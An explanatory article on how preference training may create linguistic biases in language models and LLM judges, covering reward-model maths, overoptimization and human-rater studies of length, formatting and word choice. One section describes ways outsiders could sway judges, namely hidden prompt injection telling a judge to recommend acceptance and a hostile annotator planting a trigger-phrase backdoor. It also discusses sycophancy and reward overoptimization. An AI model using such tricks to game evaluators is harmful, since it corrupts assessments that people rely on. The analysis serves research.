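# Linguistic biases left by training on human feedback, and whether they can be used to steer model judgements

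## How training on human feedback works, and how a bias could reach a model's judgements

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train it further on people's opinions of its answers, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People now also use these models to assess text such as essays, job applications, scientific papers and other models' answers. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It may score one text at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). The training that shapes how a model writes may also shape which writing it rates highly, so a judge might favour stylistic habits that human raters happened to like. A writer who knew those habits could then use them to get a better verdict.

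Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One, typical of an early language model, is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other sorts its advice under headings, with numbered steps and bullets. The second answer also has more to say, but many LLM judges would still choose it if it only spread the same three recommendations over half a page. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges picked the markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, picked it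 53 percent of the time, close to the 57 percent average for two human annotators, though two is a small number. Padding had a less consistent effect. Three judges leaned towards answers stretched to nearly three times their length without new facts, GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answers.

Such a preference does little harm when the answers have equal content, but it matters more when the plainer answer is better. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, the text-generating judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) lost between 8.7 and 19.2 points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate.

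### The training pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web and other collections. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering the user. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and outputs George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and bits of web-page metadata.

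Instruction tuning comes next. Developers collect questions and good answers, and continue the same next-token training on those alone until the model replies in the form of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For the instruction data, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

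Writing an example answer takes longer than choosing between two existing ones, so in the next step OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The data record which answer won each pair but not why, so choosing an answer for its accuracy is recorded the same way as choosing it for its tidy bullets.

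A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is a language model with its text output replaced by a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

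If the two responses have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If a scores 1 point higher, raters should prefer it in 73 percent of comparisons, and if it scores 2 points higher, in 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose raters choose markdown over plain prose 57 percent of the time when the content is the same, as Soumik's two annotators did in the opening case. Under this formula, a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would give markdown a bonus of about 0.28, because sigmoid(0.28) is about 0.57. The formula does not distinguish a bonus for format from a bonus for being right.

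In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this stage and write it π, a probability distribution over answers. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective, in the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to maximise

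E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for diverging from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after instruction tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without it, the policy would find answers that score well for bad reasons, and it might also settle on a single high-scoring answer.

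*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined a learned reward with a penalty of this kind before the chat assistants appeared. The number β sets how heavily drifting is penalised, and it can be small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with β = 0.05, and 0.0325 for larger reward models. With a penalty this weak, even a slight preference in the reward can become a strong tendency in the policy.

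Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. Lambert says DPO solves the same problem with "literally the same data". Models such as Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 used it. Much work that says "RLHF" covers both methods, so "preference training" is the safer term for any training that adjusts a model towards outputs that raters prefer. If the comparisons favour long answers, either method can train the model to favour them too.

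Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so a tuned model differs from its base model in more than one way. Many raters are also now models. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one by a frontier model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but a lot of bias. An LLM judge that is biased towards markdown can therefore pass that bias on to the next model by rating its outputs during training.

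### Surface features and linguistic bias

A surface feature is a property of a text that can change while its substance stays the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally as a function φ(x, y) that assigns a number to each prompt and answer, such as a word count or a count of hedges. The paper calls a feature spurious if an answer's true quality does not, on average, depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. A linguistic bias is a systematic preference for a surface feature beyond what it adds to quality. The main difficulty is working out how much the feature adds. Longer answers, for example, are often more complete, and in a collection where they are, length is partly a sign of a better answer.

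Three of the five recurring features are word choice, format and length. Word choice includes vocabulary, jargon and tone, while format includes headings, lists, bold type, tables and emojis. Length is the easiest to measure, but testing it fairly takes some care. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a model to lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answer. Its test allowed a reward model to have a length preference, as long as the model picked the correct answer over a wrong one equally often whether the correct one was short or long.

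Expressed confidence is the difference between "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". A reward model should take this difference into account, since a doubtful answer ought to sound doubtful. Fein and colleagues propose that a plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score higher than a hedged wrong one, with a plain wrong answer last. By this standard, a reward model is biased if it prefers a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

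Agreement means siding with what the user appears to believe or want, and it is usually called sycophancy when it comes at the expense of correctness. Agreement is only loosely a surface feature, because turning a disagreement into an agreement normally changes the claims in the answer. An experimenter can avoid this problem by holding the facts fixed and varying the opinion the user states.

For most of the others, researchers usually use paired rewrites. They change one feature, keep the content fixed, and record whether the verdict changes. The weakness of this method is that a rewrite can change more than the intended feature. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges on answers that another model had rewritten in cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tones. They concede that such a rewrite may also make an answer less clear, in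 which case a judge could be right to mark it down.

### Five links from raters to verdicts

For a bias to travel from the people who supply feedback to a verdict that somebody else can turn, five things have to be true:

1. Human raters prefer the feature beyond what it adds to quality.
2. The reward model learns that preference from their comparisons.
3. The policy, as it trains against the reward model, produces more of the feature.
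4. The tuned model, put to work as a judge, rewards the feature in texts that others wrote.
5. An outsider adds the feature to a text and gets a better verdict.

A bias could plausibly pass from human feedback to the reward model, then to the policy and its judgements, but it could also fail to carry over at any step. Evidence for one step therefore doesn't establish the others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) treats the feedback, the reward model and the policy as separate processes, each with its own failures.

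Raters' preferences can vanish or even reverse in the reward model trained on them. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise long answers so heavily that they choose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected. A reward model could also come to favour length although no rater did. If the longer answers in a dataset are nearly always the more complete ones, a reward model that counts words fits the comparisons as well as one that checks completeness. Lamparth and colleagues stress that more data of the same kind does not settle which of the two has been learned.

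A bias in the reward model may also fail to show up in the policy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, is one of the five that Fein and colleagues found to prefer wrong answers stated plainly to wrong answers that were hedged. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against the same reward model for 600 steps, and in the runs with no further adjustment, its expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. The policy seems not to have picked up the reward model's bias in this case, but the two papers measure confidence differently, and four runs with one small model prove little in general.

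Writing and judging are different tasks, so the step from the third link to the fourth also needs evidence. A model could fill its own answers with bullet points and ignore them when judging other people's. GPT-4o went through preference training like its competitors, but it treated Soumik's markdown and plain versions almost alike. Finding a bias in a reward model also does not establish one in an LLM judge, because a reward model is trained on comparisons solely to score answers, whereas an LLM judge is a general assistant following a grading instruction.

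Knowing a judge's average preference is not enough to change a particular decision. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary LLM judges and a newer type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. For most of the irrelevant cues they tried, the newer judges reversed 30 percent of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. Such a cue therefore helps candidates near the threshold much more than those far below it. An outsider trying to steer a judge also has to guess the direction of its bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 LLM judges in the same study penalize it, so advice that worked on one generation of judges can lower a candidate's score with the next.

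### Where else a judge's bias may come from

The first three links describe a causal path through preference training, but the fourth can hold without them. A judge that rewards markdown may have picked up the habit in pretraining, from text in which well-organised pages also tended to be more informative. It may have learned it in instruction tuning, where people or other models wrote the example answers in a particular style. Its developers may also have trained it on the output of an older model, a common practice that copies the older model's style without any rater expressing a preference. Finally, the judge may favour markdown because it writes in markdown itself, an example of self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour text like its own.

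Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran the most direct experiment on where tuned models' biases come from. They tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and framing effects. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. The experiment varied instruction tuning, not preference training, and anchoring is very different from a preference for bullet points. But the result undermines the assumption that any bias in a tuned model comes from the tuning.

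Sycophancy, often presented as the signature fault of RLHF, is a similar case. Casper and colleagues note that it also occurs in models that have only been pretrained, that RLHF can amplify it, and that how far RLHF causes it was unclear when they wrote. Other later training may also add a bias. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that most people preferred one of the two answers. The language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, while two specialised judges that companies had built from that model changed 26 and 27. The experiment does not show whether the extra training or the different way their verdicts were read out caused this difference. Lukassen and colleagues say that reversed verdicts describe how a judge's output changes with its input, "not why".

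Any study in this field raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether preference training caused the bias. The natural test is to compare the same model before and after that stage, or to compare models whose feedback differed in one respect. The second is whether an outsider can use the bias to change a decision. A job applicant facing an automated screener has no reason to care what caused the bias, but a developer who wants to remove it does, because cleaner feedback will not undo a bias that came from pretraining.

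### Three kinds of outsider

The most common outsiders are those whose text is being judged, such as students, applicants, researchers submitting papers, and companies whose models compete on a leaderboard. They have no access to the judge's training and can only change the style of the text. This requires the fourth link but none of the earlier ones.

Another kind of outsider supplies feedback, either as a paid contractor or as an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up or chooses between two answers. Someone who consistently favours a feature pushes the reward model towards it, and can in principle create a new bias. Casper and colleagues describe a hostile annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, which trains the model to behave harmfully in response to that phrase. They considered it unclear how feasible this was against RLHF, though similar attacks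 on instruction tuning had worked with very few examples. This outsider acts early in the process and may wait months for an effect, which anyone who later knows the trigger could exploit.

The remaining method is prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in the text, such as a line in white type telling the model to recommend acceptance. It may well be the most effective of the three, and reports of manipulated judges often group it with restyling. But it works because the model fails to separate the material it is assessing from the instructions it should follow. A judge that ignored every instruction in the submitted text would be immune to it and could still be swayed by headings and a confident tone. Models learn to follow instructions through training, but this is a general ability, and the attack doesn't depend on raters having liked any feature of style. Successful prompt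 injections are therefore not evidence of a learned linguistic bias, whereas restyling and planted feedback both bear on such a bias. Some tricks fall between restyling and prompt injection. For example, a sentence claiming that 90 percent of readers preferred this answer gives no instruction, but it is hardly a matter of style.

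## Theory: why a slight preference can become a strong habit

How much training can amplify a slight preference depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A short derivation gives the size of the effect, assuming that training reaches the best policy the objective allows.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt x, the objective is to maximise the average, over the policy's own answers, of

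r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Rafailov and colleagues solve this in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]). The product in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1, so the next step divides it by its sum over all answers, Z(x). The quantity to minimise is then −log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect, plus the KL divergence between π and

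π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. This is called an exponential tilt.

Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers a and b to the same prompt:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β).

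Suppose that two versions of a text differ only in wording and that raters choose one of them 52.4 percent of the time. That is the share Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured for abstracts rich in words that a tuned model overuses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. The multiplier exp(0.096/β) is then the raters' own odds, 1.10 to 1, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, a wording that the starting model used in 10 percent of its answers would rise to only 10.9 percent. Smaller values of β have much larger effects:

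| β | Odds of the favoured wording multiplied by | A 10 percent habit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 percent |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22.5 percent |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43 percent |
| 0.02 | 122 | 93 percent |

All four values come from real training runs. The runs mentioned earlier used 0.05, Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02.

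The example assumes that the favoured wording earns the same bonus in every answer, that the answer's other qualities vary independently of that wording, and that rewards are in Bradley–Terry units. The units matter because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If a reward model spreads its scores three times as widely, a β of 0.1 acts like one of 0.033. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies at the same β.

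Real training may also stop far from π*. In the runs where a small Llama model's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level, β was 0.02, so by the formula even a slight bonus should have produced a large shift. Either training stopped well short of the optimum, or the reward model gave no consistent bonus for confidence expressed in the Llama model's answers.

With no penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse. Even a small bonus then decides between two otherwise equal answers. With a penalty, it's less clear that the tuned model must write more uniformly than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this depends on the reward, the starting policy and the human writing used for comparison.

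### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the score depended only on a bonus for a feature found in 10 percent of answers. The best of 16 would lack the feature only if all 16 did, which has a probability of 0.9^16, or about 19 percent, so the feature would appear about 81 percent of the time. The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because only the ranking matters.

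That is an extreme case. If answers also differed in other ways that spread their scores normally with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.096 would raise the feature's share only from 10 to just under 12 percent. This dilution does not occur at the optimum of penalised training, because differences independent of the feature cancel out of the odds, which are still multiplied by the full 2.6 or 122.

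Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption of a constant bonus. For penalised training, they show that the change in a feature's share is

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

where p is the feature's share under the starting policy, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the feature. A model that firmly knows a fact, for instance, has little tendency to agree with a user's mistake for training to amplify. The exponentials also give great weight to the highest scores. A feature that lowers the average reward can still spread if a few of the answers that contain it score extremely well. Only when the penalty is strong does the gap in average reward settle the direction.

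The same paper shows why an overall percentage can mislead. Suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with the user against ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The agreeing answer wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the corrections have a higher average reward because the log-odds for the tenth (−4.6) outweigh those for the other nine (0.4 each). Converting 52.4 percent into a reward gap of 0.096 is therefore safe only if win rates are similar across pairs.

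Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selected sycophantic answers more often as N grew, and on the rest it selected them less often. This supports the prediction that sycophancy increases when it earns a higher reward, but the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. The theorems also assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

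### Why comparisons leave the reasons open

All of this takes the reward as given. Reward identifiability is the problem of whether comparisons contain enough information to recover the right reward. One ambiguity is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, even if that amount differs between prompts.

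*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains ambiguous about a reward when it is inferred from various kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity. For comparisons, if raters make random errors in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the frequency of those errors reveals how large the differences in reward are, whereas error-free choices would reveal only the order. But this result requires a very large number of judgements on every pair and errors of exactly the assumed form. It also recovers only the total reward, not the separate contributions of accuracy and format.

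Real datasets contain few judgements on any one pair, so a reward model has to generalise from features of the text. It cannot separate features that always occur together, such as length and completeness, and part of this problem remains even when longer answers are not always better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a simulation in which the choices depend only on a hidden quality. The reward model receives two sets of measurements, "core" and "spurious", and both can carry information about that quality.

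A simpler version of this set-up has one measurement of each kind, each equal to the true quality plus its own random noise. If the noise is equally large in both, the most accurate predictor gives them equal weight. More data makes the estimates of those weights more precise but doesn't reduce the weight on the spurious measurement. In this sense, a reward model that uses length as evidence of quality makes no mistake on the data it has seen. It goes wrong when a policy makes its answers longer without making them better.

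Features can become linked to quality in this way because the comparisons usually involve a model's own answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a base model that sounds more confident when it is right, which teaches the reward model that confidence is good. *Alignment Tampering* describes the same process for answers that are both biased and more polished, and warns that a model could exploit it. Collecting more comparisons may help only a little. In the simulated robot tasks of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard methods improved only slightly with more comparisons and soon levelled off, while a method that also used raters' stated reasons kept improving. Robot tasks are very different from judging prose, but in both cases a comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one option.

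A 52.4 percent share could mean that every rater leans very slightly towards one wording, that 52.4 percent always choose it and the others never do, or that many raters saw no difference and had to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either/or choices identify the average preference but cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking the same person twice would reveal lasting disagreement, and allowing "no preference" as an answer would reveal indifference.

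*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds the possibility that raters fall back on a default when they aren't reading closely. Some pattern of attention and defaults can then reconcile any proposed true reward with the percentage of raters who chose each answer. Raters might therefore choose the longer answer without liking length at all, and using a larger reward model would not reveal whether they did.

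### Optimising an imperfect reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of how an imperfect reward fails as a policy optimises against it. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

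The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to improve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and any further optimisation does harm. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early: it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although the authors warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

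Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain the fall. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They had seen policies in other experiments produce very long answers when short ones would have been better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models rely more heavily on simple features such as length. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality, so it would not have detected any bias in those judgements.

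*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. This closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

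These studies measure how far a proxy reward model departs from the gold model's choices, which they define as correct. If human raters like bullet points too much, a proxy that reproduces their taste perfectly shows no over-optimisation by this standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. A linguistic bias can therefore grow because the proxy predicts raters' preferences wrongly or because it reproduces a bias the raters already have.

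### From the formula to real features and real judges

The same mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, not just jargon, bullet points or a confident tone. If raters chose the plainer wording 52.4 percent of the time, the same tilt would make the tuned model plainer. Researchers have to measure the direction and size of each preference, and the share of answers that showed the feature before training.

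The formula also describes only what a model writes, not how it judges text. An LLM judge generates a score or the name of a winner, and unless the training prompts included grading tasks, the objective never dealt with those outputs directly. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO-trained model as "secretly a reward model", but the reward in question is a log-ratio, which anyone with both the tuned model and its starting version can calculate for any text. By construction, this log-ratio favours whatever the training made more probable, but it is not the verdict that the model generates as a judge.

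## Experiments with human raters

Some researchers measure what raters prefer by asking people to choose between paired rewrites or similarly matched texts. Others collect votes on whatever answers two models happened to give, then estimate how much each feature contributed to the votes. These votes are far more plentiful, but it is harder to isolate the effect of a feature such as bullet points, because the answer with more of them may also have been better in other ways.

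### Word choice

The 52.4 percent preference in the worked example comes from an experiment in which Juzek and Ward first looked for words that training had made more common. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, cut each in half, and had the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue the first half. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of these were also more common in its output than in the real, human-written second halves. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The direction of the change is clear enough, but the exact size of the increase for "nuanced" (over 8,000 percent) means little, because the base version used the word only once or twice in about 2.3 million words.

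Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. The tuned model wrote 500 new versions of each of 50 abstracts, working from keyword summaries. Juzek and Ward kept the versions of 90 to 110 words and dropped any that contained one of 21 well-known "AI words", such as "delve", because raters might recognise them. They scored the remaining 8,710 by their use of the newly common words, giving more weight to words whose use had grown more. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The model had written the two versions separately from the same keywords, so they could differ slightly in content as well as vocabulary.

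Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in that region. Ninety percent of the participants were from Africa. Each saw 20 of the pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8 percent of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair. Participants preferred the word-heavy version in 52.4 percent of these ratings and the plainer version in 47.6 percent.

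A chi-square test against an even split gave p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, which estimated the average preference at 0.524, with a z-value of 33.20. That z-value measures the distance from zero, but no preference would be 0.5. It implies a standard error of about 0.016 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.49 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with no preference. Whether the true figure is 0.49 or 0.55 matters because training can amplify a small preference many times over.

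Results also varied between pairs. Juzek and Ward call the variance across pairs (0.006) low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, enough for raters to prefer the plainer version in a sizeable minority of pairs. Participants differed even more (a variance of 0.104), so the average may combine people with opposite preferences. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Under the scoring rule, a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average word-heavy version's total of 7.2, so the preference reversed in the pairs that differed most by this measure. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become conspicuous, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and ask for more data.

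An earlier experiment by Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, was inconclusive. They told ChatGPT-3.5 to write two versions of each abstract, one with words such as "delves" and "surpasses" and one without. In India, 201 participants gave 607 usable ratings of 30 pairs, only about 20 per pair. They slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58 percent chose the version without the words. In the other pairs, about 52 percent chose the version with them, which could easily be chance. Forcing in words that didn't fit probably also made some abstracts worse. The later experiment avoided this problem by choosing among drafts that varied without such instructions.

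In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward also examined a popular explanation for "delve", that the word is common in the English of countries where companies recruit raters, such as Nigeria. They found no support for this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English.

Even a firm preference for these words would not prove that human feedback caused Llama to overuse them. Besides DPO, the tuned model went through instruction tuning, tool-use training and safety training. Juzek and Ward say that none of these other stages is known to cause word overuse, but Meta's comparisons are not public. Juzek and Ward's participants may also differ from hired raters, who often work under more pressure. If hurried raters treat impressive words as a sign of quality, as Juzek and Ward suspect, excluding inattentive participants may have removed the people most likely to show the effect.

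### Length and formatting in preference votes

Most of the evidence on length and formatting comes from arenas, websites where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The organisers turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. In 2024 the organisers of Chatbot Arena, a well-known example, wanted to know how much of a model's rank was due to its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the formula:

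P(A wins) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, divided by their combined total and then rescaled, so that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. Fitting the strengths and weights together estimates each model's strength with the effect of the measured style features removed. This method introduced style control to arena rankings, although the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval already corrected for length in a similar way.

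| Feature | Weight with only length, or only formatting, in the formula | Weight with both |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 |

Length was by far the strongest influence. Lists and bold type seemed to matter more before the analysis controlled for length, because long answers usually contain more of both. If two models were equally strong, one with a one-unit advantage in length would win about 56 percent of votes, while one with the same advantage in bold type would win less than 51 percent. Style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

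Later votes show the same general pattern. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. These are raw rates, so they also reflect any other advantages the longer answers had. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that some unmeasured factor may be responsible. An unmeasured factor could also explain the preference for longer answers.

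Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated how formatting, length and language features were each related to winning, with the others held constant. An answer's odds of winning were 11 percent higher if it had one standard deviation more bold type than its rival, 8.3 percent higher if it was one standard deviation longer, and 16.8 percent higher if its vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, these odds correspond to 52.6, 52.0 and 53.9 percent of the votes. Lists had no clear effect of their own. These figures are not directly comparable with the Chatbot Arena weights, which are based on differences relative to the size of the answers.

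The associations depend on context. Bold type went with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1 percent in longer conversations, where they had more to judge by. Extra length went with 44.6 percent higher odds among short answers and 6.3 percent among long ones. The preference for length also varies by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people chose longer answers most often in Hindi, where the longer answer won 85.6 percent of comparisons for relevance.

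In some settings, the preference for longer replies nearly disappears. Annotators for *SocialArena* (2026) compared short role-play replies using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. They chose the longer reply 51 percent of the time.

Tone seems to matter too. Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, used a language model to label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones in 64 percent of votes and beat negative ones in 78 percent. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54 percent of votes, probably because some users had asked the models to make fun of them.

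### When the longer answer may also be better

One objection is that voters are often right to prefer a longer or better organised answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned.

If style control removed only bias, the corrected ranking should match other measures of ability more closely than the raw ranking does. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven benchmarks. The raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the broadest of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and controlling for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The ranking corrected for formatting correlated slightly less with all seven benchmarks, although none of the differences was statistically clear. The benchmarks also omit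 some of the models that moved most, such as GPT-5.3, which in July 2026 ranked 47th on the live Compar:IA leaderboard without style control and first with it. A benchmark that checks for right answers also cannot show whether bold type made an explanation easier to follow. So the result gives no reason to think that the corrected ranking is more accurate, but it doesn't show that voters were right to reward formatting either.

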